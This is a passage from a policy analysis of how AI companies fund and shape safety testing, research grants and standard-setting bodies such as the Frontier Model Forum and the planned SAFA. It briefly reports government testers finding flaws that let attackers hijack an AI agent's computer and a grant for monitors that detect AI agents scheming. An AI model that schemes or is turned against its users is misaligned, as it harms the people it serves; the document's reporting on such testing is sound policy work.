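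Companies may also have more testers to choose from. Cavanaugh and Camilleri mention growing competition from other public bodies and American non-profits, and the AI industry plans its own standards body. If companies seek out lenient testers, an institute that publishes awkward findings could lose access without any company openly refusing to cooperate.

### What companies fixed

The British institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who cite the science department's annual report. NIST credits its agreements with encouraging "voluntary product improvements". Neither gives an example of a change a company made.

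The companies have been more specific. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that can use a computer. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. British testers also sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and some of those reports led to changes. The same month, Anthropic wrote that it had restructured its safeguards because of an attack method that government testers discovered.

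These cases do better on the track-record test than most of the university examples because an outsider can trace a specific repair to a specific finding. The companies might eventually have found the flaws themselves, but an attacker could have found them first.

However, the companies wrote these accounts themselves and had an incentive to pick cases that ended well. The repairs also served their own interests, since the flaws could have let strangers take over their customers' computers. Neither company described a finding that led it to delay or cancel a profitable model, which would be a harder test.

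Fixing one product doesn't create a safety norm, because rivals don't have to do the same. The British institute's testing software, Inspect, may spread further because it is open source and several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use it, including some in the United States. Shared testing software makes results easier to compare, much as the drug companies' kidney markers did, but developers and regulators still have to decide what score is acceptable.

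Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute could act as an "honest broker" internationally, partly because Britain is not one of the two AI superpowers. They also want it to help British companies that test and certify AI win more business. These roles could conflict. An institute responsible for building up an industry has a reason to go easy on that industry's methods, and foreign governments might wonder whether it was recommending British tests on their merits.

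### The Alignment Project

The British institute also runs the Alignment Project, a grant programme for research on making AI systems act as people intend. In February 2026 OpenAI promised £5.6 million, and further support from Microsoft and others brought the total to more than £27 million, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK-Led Global Coalition to Advance AI Safety Research* (Werner, 2026). Other supporters include Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, a Canadian research institute and Australia's AI safety institute. The money was to support about 60 projects in eight countries, an average of up to £450,000 each. Researchers can also get computing resources and mentoring from the institute's scientists.

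OpenAI provides about 21% of the funding, so the programme could survive its departure. Neither Werner nor Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) gives a figure for Microsoft or the other companies, so it is unclear whether industry provides a small part of the money or most of it. This matters more if the companies are likely to leave together.

The Alignment Project looks something like the Health Effects Institute because a public body stands between the companies and the researchers. But the Health Effects Institute has published each step of its procedure, including who picks the winners. Press accounts of the Alignment Project describe an expert advisory board that guides it, which is not the same as choosing grants. They also don't explain whether funders can read applications or see results early. Both kinds of access would be valuable to an AI company,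 since an application shows what a talented outsider thinks is worth trying next.

The board includes the prominent computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Shafi Goldwasser and Zico Kolter. Kolter joined OpenAI's board of directors in 2024. His expertise clearly makes his advice worth having, but he should have no part in decisions on grants that OpenAI helps to fund, and the institute could easily publish a rule saying so.

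Alignment also suits the companies as a topic for precompetitive research, because an AI system that ignores its instructions is dangerous to the public and useless to customers. But solving alignment would not settle whether companies should build some systems at all. The programme can therefore fund excellent, independent work and still leave out the questions its donors would least like studied.

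Some criticism came from a business rival, Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo. He told Capacity that safety also depends on where data is kept and who owns the infrastructure, and warned against depending too heavily on foreign technology companies. Civo would gain if the government bought more British cloud services, but the loss of access to Mythos 5.1 a few months later showed that the general worry about dependence was justified.

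### Paying in credits instead of cash

In October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats earlier and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) lists these contributions:

| Contributor | What it will provide |
|---|---|
| UK government | £100 million |
| OpenAI | £100 million in computing and model credits, plus access to its most capable relevant models |
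| Anthropic | Up to £100 million in model credits, model access and technical support |
| Google DeepMind | Research collaboration and possibly model access, with no value stated |
| Basecamp Research, a British AI biology company | Its models and expertise, with no value stated |

The companies' share could be up to two-thirds of the £300 million total, but Stan (2026) emphasises in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that none of it is cash. Credits cost a company less than their face value. If running its models costs 40% of the list price, for example, £100 million in credits costs the company £40 million, or less if the lab doesn't use them all.

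The lab can't use model credits to pay for salaries, laboratory equipment or an outside team to check its work. The money for these will have to come from the government's £100 million or from philanthropists, whom the government also hopes to attract. Free access to particular models will also encourage researchers to build their methods around those models. After a few years, switching to another company's models could mean redoing much of the work.

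Having two large suppliers gives the lab some protection, because it could rely on one if the other withdrew. Having two would help much less if the US government again restricted foreign access to American models, since that could affect both suppliers at once. The lab would keep its public money but could lose most of the AI it was set up to use.

Nvidia made a similar offer in the same month, pledging $250 million of computing power to UK AI safety research. Computing power is less restrictive than credits for one company's models, because researchers can use it to run any open-weight model.

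The lab's partners can comfortably support its first tasks, such as speeding up vaccine development. Its wider remit includes biological risks created by AI, and studying those seriously would mean examining whether OpenAI's or Anthropic's models could help someone make a weapon. The AI Security Institute already tests safeguards against that kind of misuse, so the government may have left this work out of the first tasks to avoid duplication. But if the new lab found such a problem, it would have to report on companies that supply its main tools.

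Ministers also have something at stake. The government announced the lab just before a Budget, in a package of more than £600 million for AI security that also included £120 million for the AI Security Institute. A public quarrel with OpenAI or Anthropic would embarrass a government that had presented their support as an achievement.

The lab will be an independent non-profit, with a scientific advisory committee drawn from universities, industry and charities. When it was announced, it had no named director, site or start date, and the government had not yet given details of the committee. The government could still ask the companies to commit their credits and access for a fixed number of years, regardless of what the lab publishes about their models.

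## Research funds, university programmes and standards bodies paid for by AI companies

The British biosecurity lab will rely on AI companies for its models, but taxpayers will provide most of its funding. MIT and Stanford run AI programmes that companies pay to join, and the members of both help decide which problems researchers work on.

### What companies join at MIT and Stanford

MIT launched its Generative AI Impact Consortium in February 2025 with six founding members: Analog Devices, Coca-Cola, OpenAI, SK Telecom, Tata Group and TWG Global. A health-data company became the seventh member in April (InterSystems, 2025). OpenAI is the only leading AI developer among the seven, so the group can't settle a norm for AI developers.

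One of the consortium's three guiding questions is how research across disciplines can lead to better, safer AI (MIT, 2025). Tata mentioned data privacy and algorithmic bias as reasons for joining. Other members' reasons were more commercial. SK Telecom expected to become more competitive, and Analog Devices wanted top researchers to work on "problems we care about". MIT's launch announcement doesn't include a fee or rules for choosing projects, except that faculty and companies set priorities together in workshops.

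The first call for proposals drew 180 submissions. MIT EECS's *Researchers present bold ideas for AI at MIT Generative AI Impact Consortium* reports 55 seed grants, plus several more projects for the founding companies to fund. MIT Media Lab's *Media Lab researchers awarded grants from MIT Generative AI Impact Consortium* reports 36 seed grants, and it isn't clear why the two numbers differ. MIT highlighted three projects, none of them about whether AI systems are dangerous: an AI reading tutor, a program that improvises with live musicians and a way to compare cities' climate policies.

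The Stanford Center for AI Safety is closer to the subject. Its researchers work on proving that AI systems behave as intended, on self-driving vehicles and aircraft, and on the failures of large language models. The center's *Executive Overview* (2026), a brochure for prospective members, lists three levels of membership at $50,000, $150,000 and $300,000 a year. Companies at the middle level can engage with one research theme, while those at the top can engage with two and support a named project or scholar.

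The brochure promises top-level members "direct influence on research direction" and says they work with faculty to define flagship projects that address the members' most pressing problems. Stanford's university-wide policy lets members only make suggestions. The brochure is consistent with this policy if "define" means "suggest", and it repeats the rule that the programme's director decides how to spend any extra money. But a company that pays $300,000 after reading the promise of direct influence will probably expect its suggestions to affect the research.

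The brochure also tells companies that association with Stanford's research signals their commitment to responsible AI "to regulators, customers, and the public". Universities rarely advertise this benefit so openly. In experiments by Besley and colleagues, a partnership between Kellogg's and Purdue hurt Purdue more than it helped Kellogg's, so Stanford may lose more from selling this association than the companies gain.

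Other terms at the Stanford Center for AI Safety are better for its independence. The centre shares all results from member funding with the public and releases its software as open source. Under earlier terms, according to the centre, core members could sit on its board of advisors, but the current membership levels don't include a seat. The centre also gets money from two US government agencies and from charities, as well as from companies.

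The centre's listed company members are Torc Robotics, Accenture and NRI, and its other sponsors include Ford, Siemens and IBM. None of the companies that make the most capable AI models is on the list. If the centre concluded that those models were unsafe to release, it would have little to fear from its members, but none of them could act on the finding.

Neither university points to a safety norm that companies have adopted because of its programme. The Stanford brochure mentions Reluplex, an algorithm for verifying neural networks that one of the programme's affiliated faculty helped develop, and another member's mental-health safety tests for language models. Both could lead to norms, but a brochure written to attract companies would surely mention any norm that companies had already adopted. MIT's consortium is less than two years old, so it is too early to conclude much from its record.

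### The companies' own forum

The leading developers meet at the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, member companies pay for it through fees and their representatives make up its board. The Forum says it doesn't lobby, but it has the same legal form as US trade associations.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six board members, one each from the four founders, Amazon and Meta. Four have job titles in policy or in public or global affairs. The forum's revenue was about $3 million in the 2025 financial year, up from $2 million. If six companies shared that equally, each would pay about $500,000, which is trivial for any of them. None could threaten the forum much by withholding its fee, since the others could easily cover it, but the forum couldn't replace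 a leading developer's participation.

To join the forum, a company must show that it can develop or deploy "frontier" models at scale, has a record of taking safety seriously and intends to contribute. The forum counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. Because models are improving so quickly, a developer several months behind the leaders could still qualify, but a university or a consumer group could not join.

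The forum has produced documents that look much more like safety norms than anything from MIT or Stanford. Several explain how to write a frontier AI framework, in which a developer states which dangerous abilities would make it add safeguards or hold back a model. In May 2025 the forum described an emerging industry consensus on when a model's biological abilities call for further tests or stronger safeguards. It also has technical reports on testing, safeguards and assessment by outsiders.

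Companies did adopt frameworks of this kind, and since January 2026 California has required the largest developers to publish theirs (Gadinis 2026, *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*). In the same Fortune article, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argues that the EU's AI Act also copied procedures that companies had already built. Voluntary practices thus became binding rules within a few years. It is harder to credit the forum with this change, because its members were writing their own frameworks at the same time and it may have mostly recorded what they had already decided to do.

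A March 2025 brief from the forum sorts the results of biological safety tests into those to publish, those to share only with trusted experts and those to keep private. Some secrecy is sensible, since a detailed account of how a model helps with virus research could help an attacker. But the brief reflects what the member companies think the public should see of their own test results. An outside panel with access to the same results could decide what to publish, and it would have less reason to hide embarrassing results.

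The same month, members signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats against them and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Banks–Schiff bill would give such sharing more legal protection. The forum hasn't published how many warnings members have exchanged or whether any company changed a model as a result, so outsiders can't yet judge whether the agreement has had any effect.

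### How the AI Safety Fund lost its independent administrator

The forum's founders also pay for outside research through the AI Safety Fund, which began in October 2023. Philanthropists contribute too, including Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and the Packard and McGovern foundations. The forum puts the fund at $12 million in its annual report and at more than $10 million elsewhere. It doesn't say how much of the money came from the companies.

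At first, a separate organisation, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* describes how the institute invited particular researchers to apply for the first round in 2024. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients, about $330,000 each on average.

The second round was an open competition. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names 11 winners from more than 100 proposals. Four are universities: Caltech, Morgan State, Illinois and Toronto. The 11 winners shared more than $5.2 million, an average of about $470,000 each. The forum says the review was rigorous but doesn't name the reviewers.

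The Meridian Institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the forum took over the fund, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The second-round awards came five months later. The fund began with an administrator between the companies and the researchers, and now belongs to an association whose board consists of company representatives. There is no sign that the companies planned this or interfered with a grant, but the fund's independence depended on one small organisation staying open. The Health Effects Institute, by contrast, has its own board and permanent committees to choose and review its studies.

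The fund's rules also limited what researchers could study. In the first round, it would pay only for work on models that companies had already released. This avoided disputes over access to unreleased models, but it meant that researchers could find a danger only after the public had been exposed to it. In the second round, the fund asked for work on biological threats, cyberattacks, AI agents and synthetic content, all serious risks that the companies already say they worry about. Research funded under these calls would not show, for example, whether chatbots make lonely people lonelier.

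Still, the fund helped the non-profit SecureBio develop a 322-question test of how well AI models can help solve practical problems in virology laboratories. Safety teams, regulators and academics can all get the test. Like the drug companies' kidney markers, it is a shared way to measure harm, and rivals find it easier to agree on how to measure harm than on what to do about it. Regulators formally accepted the kidney markers, but the forum's annual report describes no similar decision about the virology test.

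Some grantees also test the products of the fund's donors. Apollo Research, for example, evaluates leading AI models and received a grant to develop monitors that detect scheming by AI agents. A single grant creates less dependence than a yearly membership fee, but an evaluator that hopes for another grant has some reason to stay on good terms with the donors.

### Refusing the money, and leaving the room

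METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, says it doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although companies have given it free access to models and computing credits. According to Gadinis, four companies nonetheless gave it a month's access to unreleased models at the same time in spring 2026. The policy protects METR from losing income over a bad result, but METR still depends on companies for access, as the British government's institute does.

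MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and academics, takes the opposite approach with AILuminate, a safety benchmark it released in December 2024. The benchmark grades chatbots on how they respond to thousands of hazardous prompts, such as requests for help with violent crime. Staff from Google, Meta and Microsoft helped develop it alongside university researchers, and it has graded models from all three companies. Their engineers know a lot about how chatbots fail, but they also know which kinds of questions their own models handle well, and could sincerely believe those are the most important ones. MLCommons keeps many of the prompts secret, which stops developers from training models on the answers but doesn't address bias in the choice of hazards.

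The Partnership on AI tried to balance companies with critics by admitting both. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft set it up in 2016, and civil-society groups and academics joined as partners. Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned in October 2020. It wrote in its letter that it had not seen the partnership change member companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society systematically.

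That is one disappointed member's view, and other civil-society groups stayed. But it points to a problem that fee calculations for consortium-funded labs leave out. The host loses money when a company leaves but almost none when a critic does, so a host that watches only its budget may not notice until only friendly critics remain. Losing the others could still reduce public trust in the host, as the experiments with advocacy groups suggest.

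### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now want a body with more power than any of these. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a US organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organisation for US brokers. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), he thought industry would have to provide most of the money to attract top technical staff and pay for large-scale testing.

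That month the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator that would vet models with input from industry, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The plan stalled because a draft executive order didn't win enough support inside the administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

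In September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027. They tentatively call the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. The fullest account of the report is a Chinese summary, 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. It says the White House had told the companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved, and it lists four planned tasks:

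- supporting tests by outsiders before a model's release
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- working out how companies should carry out the voluntary safety promises they have already made
- certifying independent auditors

The working group hasn't decided whether SAFA should test models itself, how it would divide the work with the US government's testing centre, or who can be a member. Stan adds that nobody has set out what SAFA could do to a company that breaks its rules. The companies don't appear to have launched SAFA by early December 2026.

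The candidates under discussion for chief executive or chair included Sriram Krishnan, who advised Trump on AI, Arati Prabhakar, who ran President Biden's science office, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, and Paul Christiano were possible scientific advisers. Nobody had yet approached some of the candidates. The companies seem to want people whom both political parties and safety researchers would take seriously. Few such people have no ties at all. Christiano, for example, sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises the government's testing centre.

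### The case for an industry-funded standard setter

The case for industry funding is partly practical. Testing a frontier model takes expensive staff and a lot of computing power, and some members of the working group doubt that the US government's testing centre can keep up, according to 李. AI companies could easily afford far more testing.

Gadinis argues that any federal AI regulator would answer to the White House because, after a Supreme Court decision in June 2026, the president controls every federal agency except the Federal Reserve. The government's testing centre recently stopped publishing, reportedly on the administration's instructions, which supports his argument. He also says someone needs to write a standard for the auditors California has registered to inspect AI companies, because none exists.

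His model is the international accounting standards board, which also began as a club. Professional accounting organisations founded it in 1973. About 25 years later, the US financial markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001 its members became full-time, gave up their ties to their firms and began to draw salaries from a foundation they didn't control. In 2009 regulators gained a veto over who sits on the board, but no say over the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards.

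This fits the forum-shopping model, with a regulator as the audience that refused to be convinced. The history is less encouraging about SAFA's first few years, because the accountants took 28 years to separate themselves from their funders and did not do it out of principle. Nobody is now in a position to reject SAFA's standards until it separates from its own funders.

### Capture and exclusion

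Critics have focused on the lack of a regulator to oversee SAFA. Austin (2026) argues in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that FINRA's self-regulation works only because the SEC oversees it, and that SAFA would have no equivalent. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, similarly concludes from the history of finance that a self-regulatory organisation can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. The contrast between Responsible Care and the nuclear operators' institute supports the same conclusion.

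This objection is sound about enforcement but weaker against the rest of the plan. A shared format for incident reports would be useful even if nobody could punish a company for ignoring it. Certifying auditors is riskier. If SAFA certifies the auditors, and the companies that fund SAFA then choose and pay them, the arrangement would resemble Gujarat's old system of pollution audits. Assigning auditors at random and paying them from SAFA's budget would fix much of this problem and cost the companies very little.

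The other main complaint is about who gets left out. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. According to The Straits Times, he accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them. Cohere has an interest in objecting because it competes with all three companies, but that doesn't make the worry unreasonable.

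If testing and auditing a model cost $5 million, that would be 0.01% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year and 5% for one that takes in $100 million. A rule that is identical for everyone can therefore still protect the companies that wrote it. Open-weight developers can't repair or withdraw a model once people have downloaded it, so a standard that assumes the developer can push out a fix would suit Google, OpenAI and Anthropic much better.

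According to 李, the working group doesn't currently expect to include Meta or many open-weight developers in the first round of evaluations. The standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough, and SAFA would set that threshold. Their exclusion spares them the cost at first, but they might have no part in writing rules that eventually apply to them. It also creates a safety risk. In the British institute's tests, open models were only months behind leading closed ones at hacking, so a dangerous capability that SAFA caught in a closed model might soon appear in one that anyone could download.

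Giving smaller and open-weight developers votes from the start, with fees and testing costs based on revenue, would address much of the complaint. It would also slow agreement, as the Do Not Track talks showed.

### Other routes to a standard

At the end of September, the leaders of the main AI companies signed a voluntary agreement with the White House. Austin reads it as approving regular meetings where the companies set safety standards, which could ease their fear of competition law. The next morning, the Federal Trade Commission's chairman revealed that his agency was investigating several of the signatories over possible harm to consumers. Austin worries that the administration can approve the coordination it likes and threaten the rest. A university that hosted such meetings would face the same uncertainty, because the agreement isn't a law.

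Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026) describes proposed rules that would require annual independent examinations of companies' AI risk policies and safeguards, and public reports on them. The SEC's involvement would supply some of the outside authority that SAFA lacks. But the rules would presumably apply only to companies that list on that exchange, and a company that disliked them could list elsewhere.

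### What a limit on capability would require

A recent exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic shows how much a convener would have to settle even between two companies that both want standards. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers could pass each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), their suggested yardstick was perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The suggestion came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

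To calculate it, a tester gives the model a passage and records the probability it assigned to each word that actually came next. For N words with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If a model gave four successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity would be 4, meaning that its average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum allowed perplexity.

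Perplexity is appealing because it is a single number that anyone with the right access can calculate. Four days later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. This can make it better at those tasks without making it better at predicting text, which is what perplexity measures, so a developer could stay within a limit based on perplexity while its models became more dangerous.

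Limiting computing power instead wouldn't solve the problem. Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so a limit at that level would not have applied to them.

A convener would first need to get the companies to agree on a measure, and each has a reason to prefer one that gives its own models room to grow. The convener could test several measures on the same set of older models to see which best predicts the abilities people worry about, such as hacking. The drug companies did something similar when they compared kidney markers with damage that pathologists could see in slices of kidney. AI researchers have no equivalent of that visible damage, so they would first have to agree on what counts as a dangerous ability.

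The test passages would also have to stay secret, or a developer could train on them. A university lab could plausibly hold them and run the calculations. But it would need the probabilities that unreleased models assign to each word, which only the companies can provide.

Setting the limit itself is harder, because someone has to decide what number is too low and which safeguards justify going past it. Those are judgements about how much risk the public should bear, and a lab has no special authority to make them. A ceiling on capability also raises a legal problem because, unlike a minimum safety standard, it restricts the product that rivals compete to sell. Companies would probably want an exemption like the one in the Banks–Schiff bill before they signed. A limit that binds OpenAI and Anthropic but not Meta, open-weight developers or Chinese companies would hold only until one of the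 excluded developers passed it.
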